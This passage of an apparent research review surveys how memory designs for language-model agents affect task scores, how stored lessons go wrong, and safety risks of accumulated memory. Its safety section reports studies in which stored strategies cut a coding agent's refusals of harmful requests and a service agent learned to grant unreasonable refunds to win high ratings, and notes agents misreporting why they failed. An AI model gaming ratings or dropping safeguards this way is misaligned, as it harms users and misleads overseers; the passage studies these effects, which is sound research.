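| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The agent without memory also used fewer tokens than both memory designs on Gemini and Qwen, though it used 11 percent more than ReasoningBank on GPT-5.4-mini. On a set of office tasks, it tied with ReasoningBank. The comparison is about how to use a budget and doesn't isolate the effect of memory at an equal number of steps. The agent without memory had a second advantage because the researchers removed duplicated text from the pages it read.

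Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave all agents the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tested them on eight sets of tasks. The agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 80.3 with ExpeL, 81.6 with AWM and 81.7 with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's gain of 2.2 points is well below the 4.6 to 8.3 that Ouyang and colleagues had reported on web tasks with older models. (Lee and colleagues' version of ExpeL revised its rules against successful attempts only, so its result says nothing about failures.)

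An average score can hide tasks that an agent fails because of its memory. Lee and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent with memory failed tasks it usually solved without memory. Because agents vary from run to run, rerunning the agent without memory also produced such failures 9.7 percent of the time. The rate was similar or higher with the three existing memory designs.

Reflexion outperformed ExpeL in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). Across nine pairings of a model with a set of tasks, an ordinary agent averaged 40.6 percent, ExpeL 45.0 and Reflexion 52.9. Reflexion beat the ordinary agent in all nine, while ExpeL's effect depended heavily on the model. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's score from 70.4 to 88.0 percent but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3 to 7.2. The two designs differ in too many ways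 for these results to show that agents learn more from failures than from successes.

### Lessons that are wrong or too general

Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory to find where they diverged. In 52 percent of the failures, the agent had followed something in its memory. The lesson was wrong in 70 of these cases, valid but not applicable to the task in 41, and valid but misused in 45. In the other 28, the agent overlooked a better lesson.

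The causes of failure differed between designs. Wrong rules accounted for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures, but only 2 of AWM's 68 came from a wrong routine. In 24 others, AWM's agent applied a sound routine where it didn't fit or carried it out badly. A routine taken from a success is rarely wrong, but it may leave out the conditions that made it work.

One of ExpeL's wrong rules was that the task of examining an object under a lamp is over once the object sits beside the lit lamp. The record the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule. Lee and colleagues' own design, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the record it came from and has the agent check that record if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. Compared with the same lessons without links, this raised the average from 87.0 to 90.2 and cut the number of newly failed tasks that involved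 wrong or inapplicable lessons from 26 to 13.

Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong lessons by having GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for the same purpose, one with a correct procedure and one with an incorrect one. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, the agent solved 23 percent with no skills, 40 percent with the correct skills and 20 percent with the incorrect ones. The drop from 23 to 20 percent is about one task, so the incorrect skills did little immediate damage here.

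According to *RRM* (2026), a failure is harder to explain than a success, since a correct outcome confirms the strategy behind it while a failed attempt supports only a guess about what went wrong. *RRM* therefore stores advice on how to search differently and leaves out the failed attempt. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) shows how poor the guesses can be. In one group of its puzzles, agents got stuck because they had used up all the free holes. None of their 24 summaries mentioned this. All attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that didn't register, and 15 included advice to carry on from the failed attempt. None of 126 retries completed the level, and 79 percent ended in exactly the same dead end.

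Successes can be just as ambiguous. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training runs, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in place. The stored lesson recommended this adjustment, with the caveat that it might not have caused the success, and the robot then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. Repeating movements to stored coordinates contributed to both failures and successes. It occurred in 41 of the robot's 93 failures across all tasks and in all 14 of its successes on a nut-tightening task.

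### Safety and accumulated memory

Stored successes can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4 percent with the strategies in its input. The share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The comparison was with an empty memory, so some of the drop in refusals might come from adding any long text about coding to the input.

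The researchers also wrote 40 sets of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had earned good ratings. In one medical case, an agent whose memories showed reassurance being rated well advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models behaved unsafely in an average of 71.8 percent of cases with the memories, and in none without them. These rates measure how models respond to a misleading history, not how often one arises in use.

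A longer simulation suggests how one could arise. A customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60 and then deteriorated abruptly. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which tests for the same kind of drift, also attributes the risk to storing highly rated attempts and retrieving them for similar requests.

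Telling the agent to use its memories only for reference and to decide independently helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, and unsafe behaviour in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

### A stored failure penalises nothing

A flawed method that often passes can spread through a memory of accepted attempts, as it does under repeated filtering in weight training. The speed can be very different because a memory has no step size, and a single entry can change what the agent does on the next task, as in the refund example.

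A training penalty takes effect even if nobody knows what was wrong with the attempt, but a stored failure is only text, so its effect depends on how the model interprets it. If the text includes the real cause of the failure, it can guide the agent as a correction would. Otherwise, the agent may ignore it or copy the failed steps. Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar effect when the teacher's input included a failed program and the teacher stayed close to it.

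Storing lessons in memory avoids some of the damage that penalizing failures during training can do. The weights don't change, so probability doesn't shift onto garbled text, and a lesson affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. An agent can also write a lesson after failing every attempt at a task, when GRPO would get no signal from the reward.

Memory is also much easier to edit than weights, but choosing what to delete requires good judgment. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged those results against true answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, apparently because the system deleted useful records.

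Deleting a bad lesson leaves behind the attempts the agent made while following it. Wang and colleagues warn that the agent can later derive the same lesson from those attempts, a problem they call error reproduction. In most of the settings they examined, lessons were more likely to look harmful if they descended from a lesson that looked harmful. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks could produce it without errors passing from one lesson to the next.

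The proposed remedy is to keep the attempts and their outcomes, write new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and discard the guidance afterwards. Discarding the guidance improved results in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. Across the nine combinations, this design averaged 59.9 percent, compared with 53.5 for retrieving past attempts directly and 49.0 for retrieving stored lessons. But the old attempts remain, so the agent can still draw the same wrong conclusion from them on a later task.
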